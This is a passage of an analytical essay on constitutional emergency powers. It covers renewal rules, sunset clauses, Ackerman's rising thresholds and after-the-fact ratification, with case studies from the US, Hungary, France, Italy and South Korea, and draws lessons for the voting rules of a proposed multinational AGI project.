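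The study also found that emergencies were more often unlawful where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one. More grounds make it easier to declare an emergency lawfully, so if violations depended only on the number of restrictions, these countries should have had fewer of them. This suggests that other factors matter too. Perhaps governments that want wide discretion both write permissive clauses and ignore the limits that remain. If so, a joint project could not get its leading member to comply by making the clause more permissive.

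### Why democracies broke more rules in the pandemic

The pattern of violations changed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk of unlawful behaviour was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency clauses.

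Respect for the law is unlikely to have made governments break it. Violations may have been easier to find in countries with independent courts and a free press, which produce judgments and news stories when a government oversteps. Elsewhere, nobody may notice or dare to say so. Another possible explanation is that democratic governments had to stretch their constitutions to do things the drafters had not imagined, while an autocrat who can already close shops and forbid meetings does not need an emergency to do so.

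If detection explains much of the result, a low number of recorded violations is not reassuring, since an AGI project with no inspectors would record none. The explanation also raises a question about the earlier study, in which autocracies had more recorded violations even though theirs should be harder to detect. Either the gap between autocracies and democracies in ordinary emergencies is larger than the recorded violations suggest, or the pandemic really led law-abiding governments to act differently. The second possibility would be a concern for a project made up mostly of democracies, because its members might also act differently in an unprecedented crisis.

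### An older disagreement and newer datasets

Two older studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether emergency clauses protect people. As Bjørnskov and Voigt describe them in *Emergencies*, Davenport (1996) found that governments were less willing to use repression, even under domestic pressure, if their constitution mentioned emergencies. Keith and Poe (2004) found more human rights abuses where the emergency clause placed tighter constraints on the executive.

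The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Davenport looked at whether a clause existed and at restrictions on political and civil liberties, while Keith and Poe looked at how strict the clause was and at physical abuses during domestic turmoil. A government with a clause might ban fewer newspapers because the clause defines what it may do, but a government facing a strict clause might turn to secret detention because it has no lawful alternative.

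Keith and Poe's result has the same weakness as the finding about second chambers. Countries often write strict limits after a period of abuse, and the police and soldiers who committed the abuses may still be in their jobs. Strict clauses would then be correlated with abuse even if they reduced it. In *Constitutions of Exception*, Katz and McCubbins argue a third position, that clauses allowing a government to suspend the constitution threaten democratic stability. These clauses often interrupt scheduled elections and bring the military into government, and they are much broader than a rule for setting aside a veto.

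Newer datasets may help with some of these problems. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) introduced a record of the emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. Many countries changed their clauses in that period, so researchers could compare a country with its own past. *EmPower Data* (Stewart 2024) lists declarations of emergency and martial law from 1995 to 2022 and, where possible, the places they targeted. A 2026 article, *Defining martial law*, introduces the dataset. Researchers can use it to distinguish an army's control of one province from a nationwide health measure, which a simple count of emergencies treats as the same event. Researchers cannot learn from either dataset why a government chose its clause or the timing of its declaration.

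### What averages over states can tell nine governments

An average over more than a hundred countries can give only a starting estimate for a joint AGI project, which would be a single organisation with a handful of members. If 13% of emergencies are unlawful and the project has three during its lifetime, the chance that at least one will be unlawful is about 34%. That estimate could be far too high, because the sample includes autocracies and some of the violations may have been minor. It could also be too low, because few of those governments had as much to gain as whoever controlled an AGI project would.

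The findings on who declares and who evades should carry over to an AGI project better than those on flood deaths, which depend on hospitals and building codes that have no counterpart in such a project. The decision to declare an emergency depends on what the holder of the power gains and what stands in its way, and any government might weigh those, whether it is overriding its own citizens or its allies. However, the data contain no case of one government suspending the votes of others.

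Cross-country data give some reason to limit the powers a fast-track clause grants before requiring more members to approve its use. Larger emergency powers were associated with more declarations during the pandemic, slower returns to normal and more deaths in disasters, while the results for approval rules are weak and inconsistent. The three findings about larger powers are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from the same two economists and rely heavily on the same index. If that index mostly identifies countries with unaccountable governments, all three could be wrong for the same reason.

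In Peltz's results, the democracies that abused emergencies less had an independent court and an opposition with the power to investigate. Intelsat for AGI would have no opposition party, and its eight smaller founders could investigate the largest only if the treaty gave them access to its data centres.

Cross-country averages are a reasonable guide for people writing a national constitution, who usually cannot tell who will be in power when the next crisis comes. But the founders of Intelsat for AGI would know that the US was likely to hold the emergency powers, so they could also look at how US presidents have used such powers. In February 2019, for example, President Trump declared a national emergency to try to get money for a wall on the Mexican border.

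## Expiry dates and renewal votes in practice

President Trump's 2019 border-wall emergency would end after a year unless he renewed it. He renewed it in 2020 and again in January 2021, five days before he left office. President Biden ended it on his first day, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in 2025. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border* (2026) renewed the 2025 emergency for another year.

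Each of these emergencies had a sunset clause, so it would end unless there was agreement to renew it. Suppose the founders of Intelsat for AGI treated emergency votes as major decisions, which any four of the nine could block. If ending an emergency took a vote, four founders who supported it could keep it going against the other five. If continuing it took a vote, four who opposed it could end it by blocking renewal.

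An expiry clause is therefore only as strong as its renewal procedure, and it usually fails in one of three ways. Renewal can become routine, as it did when an all-Nazi Reichstag renewed the Enabling Act. The holder can also declare a new emergency on different grounds when the old one expires, or the legislature can move the emergency powers into ordinary law, where they have no expiry date. A holder can also ignore the date, although some blockchain systems prevent this with software that ends an emergency power on schedule.

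### Routine renewal in the United States

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because old emergencies had never ended. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, according to Little (History.com). The committee also found that Congress had granted presidents more than 470 emergency powers, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025).

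The Act ended the four old emergencies and set limits on new ones. Each would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress would meet every six months to consider ending it, and could end it by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed that last limit in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had let either of its houses overrule immigration officials who allowed someone to stay in the country, and the House had done this to Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto. Ending an emergency without the president's signature broke the same rule, so Congress amended the Act in 1985, and presidents can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president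 with 34 loyal senators out of 100 can keep any emergency going. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the required majority "effectively insurmountable".

In 2019 both houses voted to end the border emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress did not override him. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end an emergency he had declared to put tariffs on Canadian goods. The House passed a similar resolution by 219 to 211 in February 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) expected another veto. With the same numbers voting, overriding a veto would have taken 66 senators and 287 representatives.

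Congress has ended only one emergency, the one for Covid-19, in April 2023. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that President Biden opposed ending it. He still signed the resolution, so Congress did not need a two-thirds vote to override a veto. Congress has almost never held the votes that its own law requires every six months.

*Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (Brennan Center, 2026) lists 91 US declarations up to late June 2026, of which about 51 appeared to be still in force. There were 34 in force in October 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), and 48 in 2025. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, although the hostages came home in January 1981. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026). An emergency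 over Libya is still in force fourteen years after the death of its ruler, Muammar Qadhafi, and the latest renewal notice still cites the danger of his family diverting assets (White House, 2026). Missing the renewal deadline need not matter much. In 2018 the president "continued" one of the Iran emergencies two months late, when it had technically lapsed.

Most of the fifty emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president freeze foreign assets only after declaring an emergency, and the emergency must stay in force as long as the sanctions do. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds surprisingly little abuse of the other emergency powers before 2019. Presidents had made only five declarations that did not involve IEEPA,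 all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. The expiry date has also occasionally ended an emergency. The swine flu emergency of 2009 seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it.

But presidents can use the same easy renewal for domestic policy. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office, and federal agencies have relied on it to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews. According to Diamond, he extended it in January 2026 without further explanation. A president can also declare a new emergency after an earlier one lapses. An emergency over electricity grid security, declared in May 2020, apparently lapsed without renewal, and the president declared a new one in August 2026, in an order that the White House published as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*.

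The courts have been more willing to limit what an emergency allows than how long it lasts. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump had imposed them after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court reasoned that the Act lets a president "regulate" imports, but that taxing them is a separate power that the Constitution gives to Congress. The administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A month later Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year.

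The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill in Congress, would reverse the default by ending each new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Under the June 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), each renewal would also need Congress's approval. Committees backed earlier versions in 2019 and 2024, but neither became law. A president can veto this bill too, so in practice the holder of the powers has to agree to the reform. The founders of a joint AGI project would find it much easier to write the stricter default into the original treaty than to add it once a member relied on renewing its own powers.

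### Monthly votes in El Salvador

El Salvador has a rule much like the one in the ARTICLE ONE Act. A state of emergency there lasts 30 days, and only the Legislative Assembly can extend it. The Assembly approved the current one on 27 March 2022, during a burst of gang killings, and has extended it every month since. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports the 57th extension, which runs until 27 December 2026. The police and army have arrested more than 93,000 people under it, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026).

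The monthly votes are not close. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) records that 57 of the Assembly's 60 members voted for the October extension. President Bukele's party dominates the Assembly, which replaced the judges of the country's constitutional court in 2021. Requiring renewal every week would only have produced more votes with the same result.

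The argument for renewal has also changed, and it is now hard to see what would end the emergency. The Assembly acted in 2022 because killings had surged, and it now extends the measure because they have nearly stopped. News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) presents the September extension as a way to continue the "climate of peace" and reports 1,212 days without a homicide since the emergency began. Supporters can reasonably say that the gangs might return if the police lost these powers. But if both a rise and a fall in killings are treated as reasons to renew, no homicide figure can count against the emergency.

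An AGI project could easily get into the same position. If nobody stole a model during an emergency declared to prevent theft, the holder of the emergency powers could say that they had worked and should continue. The members would need to agree at the start on what would count as the end of the danger.

### New grounds in Hungary

In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. The government gave up the power in June, but declared a second pandemic emergency in November, which parliament extended several times. It was due to end on 1 June 2022. In the last week of May, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country, and the government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine. The pandemic emergency ended on time, but rule by decree continued without a gap.

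The war in neighbouring Ukraine meant that Hungary's new grounds had some basis in fact, but each new ground restarts the time limit. Orbán's party also had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so it could add a ground when none on the existing list applied. Similarly, the leading member of an AGI project might declare an emergency over a stolen model, then another over a rival's progress, and never need a difficult renewal.

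Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and parliament elected Péter Magyar prime minister on 9 May, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026), citing the European Commission's findings, reported that Hungary had ended its emergency regime by November. Rule by decree had continued through repeated deadlines while the same party controlled the renewals, and it ended only after a change of government.

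Even then, the new government kept a separate emergency over migration, which dates from Europe's refugee crisis of 2015 and 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) reports that the government extended the measure to 31 December, although the conditions to justify it were absent. It lets police send people back to Serbia without examining their individual cases, according to Pester Lloyd's *UNHCR kritisiert Ungarns Verlängerung des Notstands* (2026). Magyar's government inherited this power and found it useful enough to renew, much as American presidents of both parties have renewed each other's emergencies.

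### From emergency law to ordinary law in France

A 1955 French law allows the government to declare a state of emergency for up to 12 days, and only parliament can extend it beyond that. President Hollande's government declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, when terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Officials could then search homes and put people under house arrest without asking a judge first.

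France's parliament extended the emergency six times. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within days parliament extended the emergency for another six months.

France's state of emergency finally ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Macron signed a law that kept modified versions of its main powers. Officials could still search homes, restrict suspects' movements, close places of worship and set up security zones, but only to prevent terrorism. A judge now had to authorise each search, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. The law set these four powers to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

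Critics can fairly call this a state of emergency that never quite ended. A defender could answer that France faced a lasting terrorist threat, and that a debated law involving judges is a better response than an endless emergency. Both descriptions fit the facts, so a power's survival does not by itself prove capture. How the power became permanent also matters. The French parliament passed the 2017 law by its normal procedure. The equivalent in an AGI project would be a permanent rule change that met the ordinary threshold with every veto in force. Making the same change permanent while the vetoes were suspended would be much more worrying.

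### What the PATRIOT Act's deadlines forced

The best evidence for sunset clauses comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent, which resembles France's record, but it kept deadlines on the other two and on a related power from 2004.

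| Power | What it allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen of the sixteen expiring provisions | Various, including more sharing of information between police and intelligence agencies | Permanent since 2006 |
| Roving wiretaps | Following a suspect from one phone to another under a single court order | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| Business records (section 215) | Demanding records and other "tangible things" from companies, with a court order | Lapsed in March 2020 |
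| "Lone wolf" surveillance (2004) | Watching a foreign suspect with no known link to a terrorist group | Lapsed in March 2020 |

The three powers lapsed because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on the terms of another extension. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the deadline, so the lapse took effect gradually.

The deadlines also led to some review. Congress held a long series of hearings in 2005, and the 2006 law ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI was using section 215 and national security letters, which demand customer records without a judge's approval. The first audits, in 2007, found that the FBI had repeatedly misused the letters, so the deadlines helped to expose the abuse of a power that had no expiry date.

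Later deadlines achieved less until the public learned what the government was doing. In 2010 and 2011 Congress extended the three powers with little change, while the government was secretly using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed this in June 2013. The three powers lapsed at the next deadline, 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. A federal appeals court had ruled a few weeks earlier that section 215 never authorised the programme, so it might have ended anyway. But because of the deadline, the programme's supporters needed a new law to keep the powers, and opponents could demand changes in return.

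The difference between 2011 and 2015 suggests that a deadline is most useful when the people voting know how the holder has used the power, which is another reason to give an AGI project's members access to its data centres.

### Ackerman's rising threshold

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a sunset clause with rising-threshold renewal, meaning that the majority needed to extend an emergency grows with repeated extensions. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature extended it for about two months. A second two-month period would need 60%, a third 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman took the idea from South Africa's constitution, where the first extension of an emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%.

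Ackerman reasons that frightened legislators will approve almost anything at first, so a high threshold at the start would either obstruct a necessary response or be met too easily to matter. As the shock fades, more of them should begin to have doubts. Because the threshold rises, a smaller minority can end the emergency at each successive vote, and a government that expects this has reason to plan for its end. Ackerman would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that legislators know enough to vote sensibly.

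In a body of nine members, the percentages round up to whole votes. The last column uses the vote shares of Intelsat for AGI at its founding, when the US would hold 77.6%.

| Stage | Threshold | Votes needed, with one vote each | Members who can block it | Could the US pass it alone on vote share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None | None | No vote takes place |
| First two months | Majority | 5 | 5 | Yes |
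| Next two months | 60% | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Next two months | 70% | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Each later two months | 80% | 8 | 2 | No, but one average-sized ally would be enough |

If each member has one vote, the scheme returns power to the members quite quickly. An ordinary major decision needs six of the nine founders, so the emergency rule is easier to satisfy only until the first renewal. After that, extending the emergency takes at least as many founders as an ordinary decision, though one renewal would still cover every decision the holder made in the next two months.

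If votes are weighted by equity, the scheme hardly restrains the US. The US could sustain an emergency alone for more than six months, and then indefinitely with one ally. All eight other founders would have to vote together to stop it. A percentage threshold in the treaty therefore means little until the members have agreed how votes are counted.

Votes in France and El Salvador give a rough idea of how the thresholds might have worked. French deputies approved the third extension, in May 2016, by 46 votes to 20, or 69.7%, just short of the 70% that Ackerman would have required at that stage. But most of the 577 deputies were absent, and the government would surely have brought more of its supporters if the result had been in doubt. In El Salvador the thresholds would have changed nothing, since 57 votes out of 60 is 95%. Rising thresholds protect a minority only if it still holds enough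 seats to block a renewal. They would not have stopped Hungary's government either, unless an emergency on new grounds counted as a renewal of the old one.

Ackerman's periods would also be long for an AGI project. He was thinking of terrorist attacks, after which the police need time to find out whether another is coming. Two weeks of acting alone plus a first term of two months comes to about 74 days, most of the 93-day lead that Raschka calculated for the best proprietary models. By the members' first difficult vote, the holder of the emergency powers might already have done what they would have wanted to prevent.

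Shorter periods worsen the opposite problem, that emergency powers may lapse during a real crisis. Suppose a rival state remains close to a dangerous system for two years. After about six months, renewing the emergency would need the votes of eight of the nine founders, so the rival could end it by persuading or threatening two of them. Two founders who accepted that the danger was real might also hold out for a larger share of the profits, knowing that the others could not proceed without them. A holder of the powers who foresaw this might rush risky work through before the threshold rose.

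Ackerman's scheme offers a partial answer, because the project can still act under its ordinary rules after the emergency ends. If seven founders still believed in the danger, they could not renew the emergency, but they could pass each major decision in the usual way, provided the US was among them. The difficulty arises if only five still believed in it, because the project would then be unable to act against a danger that most of its founders considered real. This is the deadlock the fast-track clause was supposed to prevent.

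## Legislative approval after the fact

Ackerman's scheme has no vote in the first week or two of an emergency. Retrospective ratification could cover those days without delaying action, because the vote comes after the holder of emergency powers has acted. How well this works depends partly on what happens to the measure if nobody votes.

### Lapse unless approved, or stand unless annulled

A constitution can make an emergency measure lapse unless the legislature approves it, as Italy's does with government decrees. Or it can let the measure stand unless the legislature annuls it, as the Weimar constitution did in Article 48 and South Korea's does for martial law.

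If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, the choice between requiring approval and allowing annulment matters only in a tie. It matters much more when some members are absent, undecided or afraid. Suppose a body of nine needs five votes to do anything, and four members support an emergency measure, three oppose it and two will not commit themselves. If the measure needs approval, it lapses because its supporters are one vote short, but if it stands until annulled, it continues because its opponents are two votes short.

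Suppose a body of *n* members needs *q* votes to act. A measure that needs the body's approval survives with *q* supporters, while a measure that stands until annulled survives if *n* − *q* + 1 members don't vote to annul it. Under the six-of-nine rule in Intelsat for AGI, a measure would need six supporters in the first case, but in the second it would survive if only four members didn't vote to annul it. Raising the threshold therefore protects members who doubt the measure if it needs approval, but protects the holder of the power if the measure stands until annulled.

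The default also affects who gains if the legislature cannot meet. A government that needs approval has to convene the legislature, while one that fears annulment would rather prevent it from meeting, as Hindenburg did by dissolving the Reichstag in July 1930. But under an approval rule, if an invasion or a cyberattack stopped legislators from meeting, a measure they would have supported would lapse when they most needed it.

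### Gross's case for breaking the law openly

Both rules assume that the law lets somebody act first, but Oren Gross's "extra-legal measures" model is for crises in which it doesn't. Gross (2003) argues in *Chaos and Rules* that officials who believe a disaster leaves them no lawful remedy may break the law, provided they openly admit what they have done and why. The public, directly or through its representatives, can then punish the officials by prosecuting them, suing them or removing them from office. It can also ratify what they did, for instance through an act of the legislature protecting them from lawsuits, a jury acquittal or re-election.

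The aim is to protect the ordinary law. Justice Jackson worried that when a court stretches a rule to cover a crisis, the rule stays stretched afterwards. An official who breaks the rule and says so leaves it unchanged. Gross calls this doing "a little wrong" to achieve "a great right", a phrase adapted from *The Merchant of Venice*. In the play, Portia refuses such a request because others would follow the example, and Machiavelli wanted a lawful dictatorship for the same reason.

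Officials who act cannot be sure that ratification will follow, and Gross relies on this uncertainty to make them hesitate. But ratification comes easily once an act has succeeded or nobody can undo it, because punishing a success looks ungrateful and condemning something irreversible may seem pointless.

Approval after the fact is a serious problem for decisions about AI. Suppose a member of a joint project fears a rival and deploys an untested model without the others' consent, and the model has a 90% chance of behaving safely. Nine times out of ten, the others will vote after a success and probably forgive the member. If the model behaves unsafely, they may be unable to punish anyone. A vote held after the outcome is known therefore gives too little weight to the risk, which a veto is partly meant to limit.

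The prospect of punishment can also make someone with emergency powers refuse to give them up. The Roman biographer Suetonius reports that Caesar, after his decisive victory in the civil war, said he would have been condemned in court if he had not turned to his army. Historians disagree about how likely he was to be prosecuted. Still, Gross's model works best on officials who expect to leave office and face a court, and they are probably less dangerous than officials who don't.

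### What Congress ratified in 1861

Abraham Lincoln's first months as president are the usual American example. When Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, Congress was not due to meet until December. Lincoln called it back for 4 July, 80 days later, and could act alone until then. He wrote to the returning Congress that he had taken some military measures, "whether strictly legal or not", believing that it would readily ratify them.

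| Lincoln's measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Calling up 75,000 militia | Congress ratified it in August 1861, though an existing statute probably allowed it |
| Enlarging the regular army and navy and recruiting three-year volunteers | Congress ratified it in August 1861 |
| Blockading Southern ports | The Supreme Court upheld it by 5 to 4 in 1863 |
| Suspending habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention) | Congress did not ratify it in 1861, but authorised suspensions in March 1863 |
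| Advancing $2 million to private citizens to buy supplies | The House censured the former war secretary in 1862 over part of the spending |

Congress ratified President Lincoln's orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers in a single section of an act that raised soldiers' pay. The section approved the orders as if Congress had authorised them in advance. Congress passed the act on 6 August 1861, 16 days after the Union army lost the battle of Bull Run. It had very little freedom to refuse, because a refusal would have cast doubt on the legal basis of the army defending Washington, and most of the members from the seceding states had already left.

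But Congress never held a final vote on a broader resolution that would also have endorsed the suspension of habeas corpus. Chief Justice Roger Taney had already held in May that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, and Lincoln had continued the suspension anyway. The army kept its prisoners even though Congress did not act, because nothing in the Constitution made a suspension lapse if Congress failed to approve it.

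Lincoln fits Gross's model only in part. He was most candid where he could be most confident of approval. He nearly admitted that he had broken the law by enlarging the army, and when the House censured the former war secretary, he replied that he and the rest of the cabinet were at least equally to blame. But he argued that he had not broken the law by suspending habeas corpus.

### Indemnity acts in Britain and its empire

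Britain had a more regular practice. Officials who broke the law in an emergency could ask Parliament for an indemnity act, which protected them from prosecution and lawsuits. The jurist A. V. Dicey, whose *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885) became the standard account, called such an act the legalisation of illegality. He thought officials stayed careful because they had to act before they knew whether, or how far, Parliament would protect them.

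In September 1766, after a bad harvest, the government banned grain exports by royal proclamation while Parliament was not sitting. Ministers first defended the ban as lawful because it was necessary. The Lord Chancellor, Camden, said it was at worst a "forty days' tyranny". Parliament rejected this defence and passed an indemnity act in which it declared the ban illegal but necessary for the public good. This is close to what Gross has in mind, since nobody was punished and nobody could later cite the ban as proof that the king had such a power.

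Indemnity could also become routine. English law required holders of public office to take communion in the Church of England, but from the 1720s until 1828 Parliament passed an act almost every year to protect those who had not. People could then plan to break the law, expecting the next act to protect them, which largely removed the uncertainty that Dicey and Gross rely on.

In 1865 the governor of Jamaica, Edward Eyre, declared martial law after a riot at Morant Bay, and his forces killed more than 400 people. The Jamaican legislature, which mainly represented the planters he had been protecting, then passed an indemnity act. The act needed the governor's assent, and Eyre gave it himself. Phillips, a man the authorities had imprisoned and flogged, sued Eyre in England. His lawyers argued that Eyre could not rely on a law he had helped to make, but in 1870 the court held that the act protected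 him.

In Intelsat for AGI, the US would be in Eyre's position if it held the emergency powers and also voted on whether to ratify its own use of them.

### Italy's sixty days

Italy has the best-known rule that emergency measures lapse unless the legislature approves them. Article 77 of its 1947 constitution lets the government issue a decree with the force of law in "extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency". The government must present the decree to parliament the same day, and if parliament does not convert it into a statute within 60 days, it loses effect from the beginning. Parliament can pass a separate law to deal with what people did under the decree.

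Italian governments got around the deadline by reissuing decrees that had lapsed. A 1988 law barred them from renewing a decree that either chamber had voted down, but not one that had lapsed because parliament ran out of time. A government unsure of its majority was therefore better off avoiding a vote. By the mid-1990s, governments were issuing hundreds of decrees a year, most of them reissues, and some measures stayed in force for years without parliament's approval.

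In judgment 360 of 1996, Italy's Constitutional Court ruled that a government may not reissue a lapsed decree with substantially the same content unless it has new and extraordinary reasons of urgency. Reissuing largely stopped after the ruling. This is one of the clearer cases of a legal limit changing what governments do, since the political system was the same before and after. Governments then used confidence votes more often, forcing deputies to convert the decree into law or bring the government down. They still rely heavily on decrees, but they now need a vote for each one.

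The Court left one gap when it said that parliament could cure the defect in a reissued decree by converting it into law. Even an unconstitutional extension could therefore become valid if a majority later accepted it. The ruling also worked only because governments obeyed the Court.

A rule like Italy's also has a physical limit. A lapse "from the beginning" works for a tax because the state can refund it, but nobody can take back model weights once a member has published them, or make a rival forget what it learned from a test.

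### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, although there was no war or uprising. He accused the opposition, which held a large majority in the National Assembly, of paralysing the state by impeaching officials and cutting the budget.

The constitution requires the president to notify the Assembly of martial law without delay, and to lift it if a majority of all 300 members demand this. Yoon tried to prevent the vote. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict (in English, *SPECIAL NOTE*), he told an army commander that the members inside seemed to be short of a quorum, so the troops should "break down the doors" and drag them out. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke in through the windows. The national police chief, whom Yoon called six times, ordered a complete blockade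 of the building. Officers also set out to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Speaker and the party leaders.

Some members climbed over the walls and others never got in. At about 1 a.m., 190 members (India TV, 2025) voted to end martial law, with none voting against. The motion needed 151 votes, so it would have failed if the police had kept out another 40 members. Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring it.

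The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than necessary, and the vote suspended him from office. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him by 8 votes to 0.

Yoon had argued that martial law ended too quickly to do any harm, but the Court replied that the grounds for impeachment arose when he imposed it. Gross's model depends on reviewers judging the decision to use emergency powers rather than its outcome, as the Court did here, but they seldom do. The Court also rejected Yoon's claim that he had meant the declaration only as a warning. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong quotes the Court's view that martial law requires "an actual crisis" beyond the capacity of the police, so a president's own sense of crisis is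 not enough.

The criminal cases took longer. On 19 February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison. According to Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026), the judge found that he had tried to seize the Assembly and establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time. Yoon has appealed, and Hwang (2026), in *Two years after martial law*, reports that prosecutors have asked for the death penalty and that the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027. A separate seven-year sentence, which covers Yoon's obstruction of his own arrest and the preparation of a martial law document after the event, became final in July 2026. The Constitutional Court had found that his declaration lacked the ministers' signatures that the law requires.

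Yoon was also convicted of ordering drone flights into North Korea in the months before the declaration, to provoke a response that would give him a pretext for martial law. An appeal court cut his sentence for this from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If the conviction stands, it is unusually direct evidence for Rooney's hypothesis that leaders may invite crises to gain emergency powers.

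### What made the annulment work

South Korea and Weimar Germany had similar rules allowing a legislative majority to end an emergency, and in both countries a majority voted to do so. The most important legal difference is that South Korean presidents have been unable to dissolve the Assembly since 1987. Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag with a signed order, but Yoon had to use troops, and soldiers can easily see that something is wrong with an order to drag legislators out of their chamber.

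The Assembly also had a hostile majority before the crisis began. Members from outside Yoon's party cast 172 of the 190 votes to end martial law, enough to pass the motion without his party. Other countries cannot easily copy this advantage, because the same majority was Yoon's reason for declaring martial law. A president whose party controlled the Assembly would have had less reason to declare it, but the Assembly would also have been less likely to stop him.

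The Constitutional Court attributed the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Yeo and Foreman (2026) give more of the credit for South Korea's recovery to institutions, especially its independent courts. The courts certainly affected what happened to Yoon later, but none ruled before the Assembly voted. They can help explain that night only if the soldiers hesitated because they expected a court to judge them. That is plausible, though the expectation would be recent. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, notes that Korean courts condemned the emergency decrees of earlier rulers only after the country became a democracy.

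The last condition was Yoon's own compliance, because only the president can lift martial law in South Korea. He did so about three and a half hours after the vote. If he had refused and enough soldiers had obeyed him, martial law would have continued despite the vote. He had also planned badly, so a more careful attempt might have succeeded against the same rules.

South Korea has since fixed part of the problem. A law of July 2025 bars soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). Six parties also proposed a constitutional amendment. As Kim and Shim (2026) describe it, martial law would end at once if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. If a blockade kept members out of the building, martial law would then lapse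 after 48 hours because they could not approve it. A president could still do a lot of damage in that time, so it was sensible to keep the immediate vote as well.

The amendment failed in May 2026. It needed the consent of 191 members, but Yoon's former party stayed away and only 178 attended, according to Son (2026), in *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*. A minority blocked the reform by staying away, much as a minority could have ended martial law under the proposed rule. The new Speaker wants to try again in 2027, but Son (2026), in *Opposition rejects speaker's proposal to change Constitution*, reports that the party repeated its opposition in November.

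### Canada's nine-day emergency and its reviewers

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 combines the two defaults. A declaration takes effect immediately, but the government must soon ask both houses of Parliament to confirm it. The declaration stands until it expires or either house votes it down. A public order emergency expires after 30 days unless the government extends it with Parliament's approval. The Act also requires an inquiry afterwards.

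Justin Trudeau's government first used the Act on 14 February 2022. Truckers and other protesters, many of them angry about Covid-19 restrictions, had blocked border crossings and, for more than two weeks, central Ottawa. The emergency measures let the government ban some gatherings and direct banks to freeze protesters' accounts. Police cleared central Ottawa within a week, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February. Several bodies have since reviewed the decision, and Bronskill (2026) sets out the later findings in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*.

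| Reviewer | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
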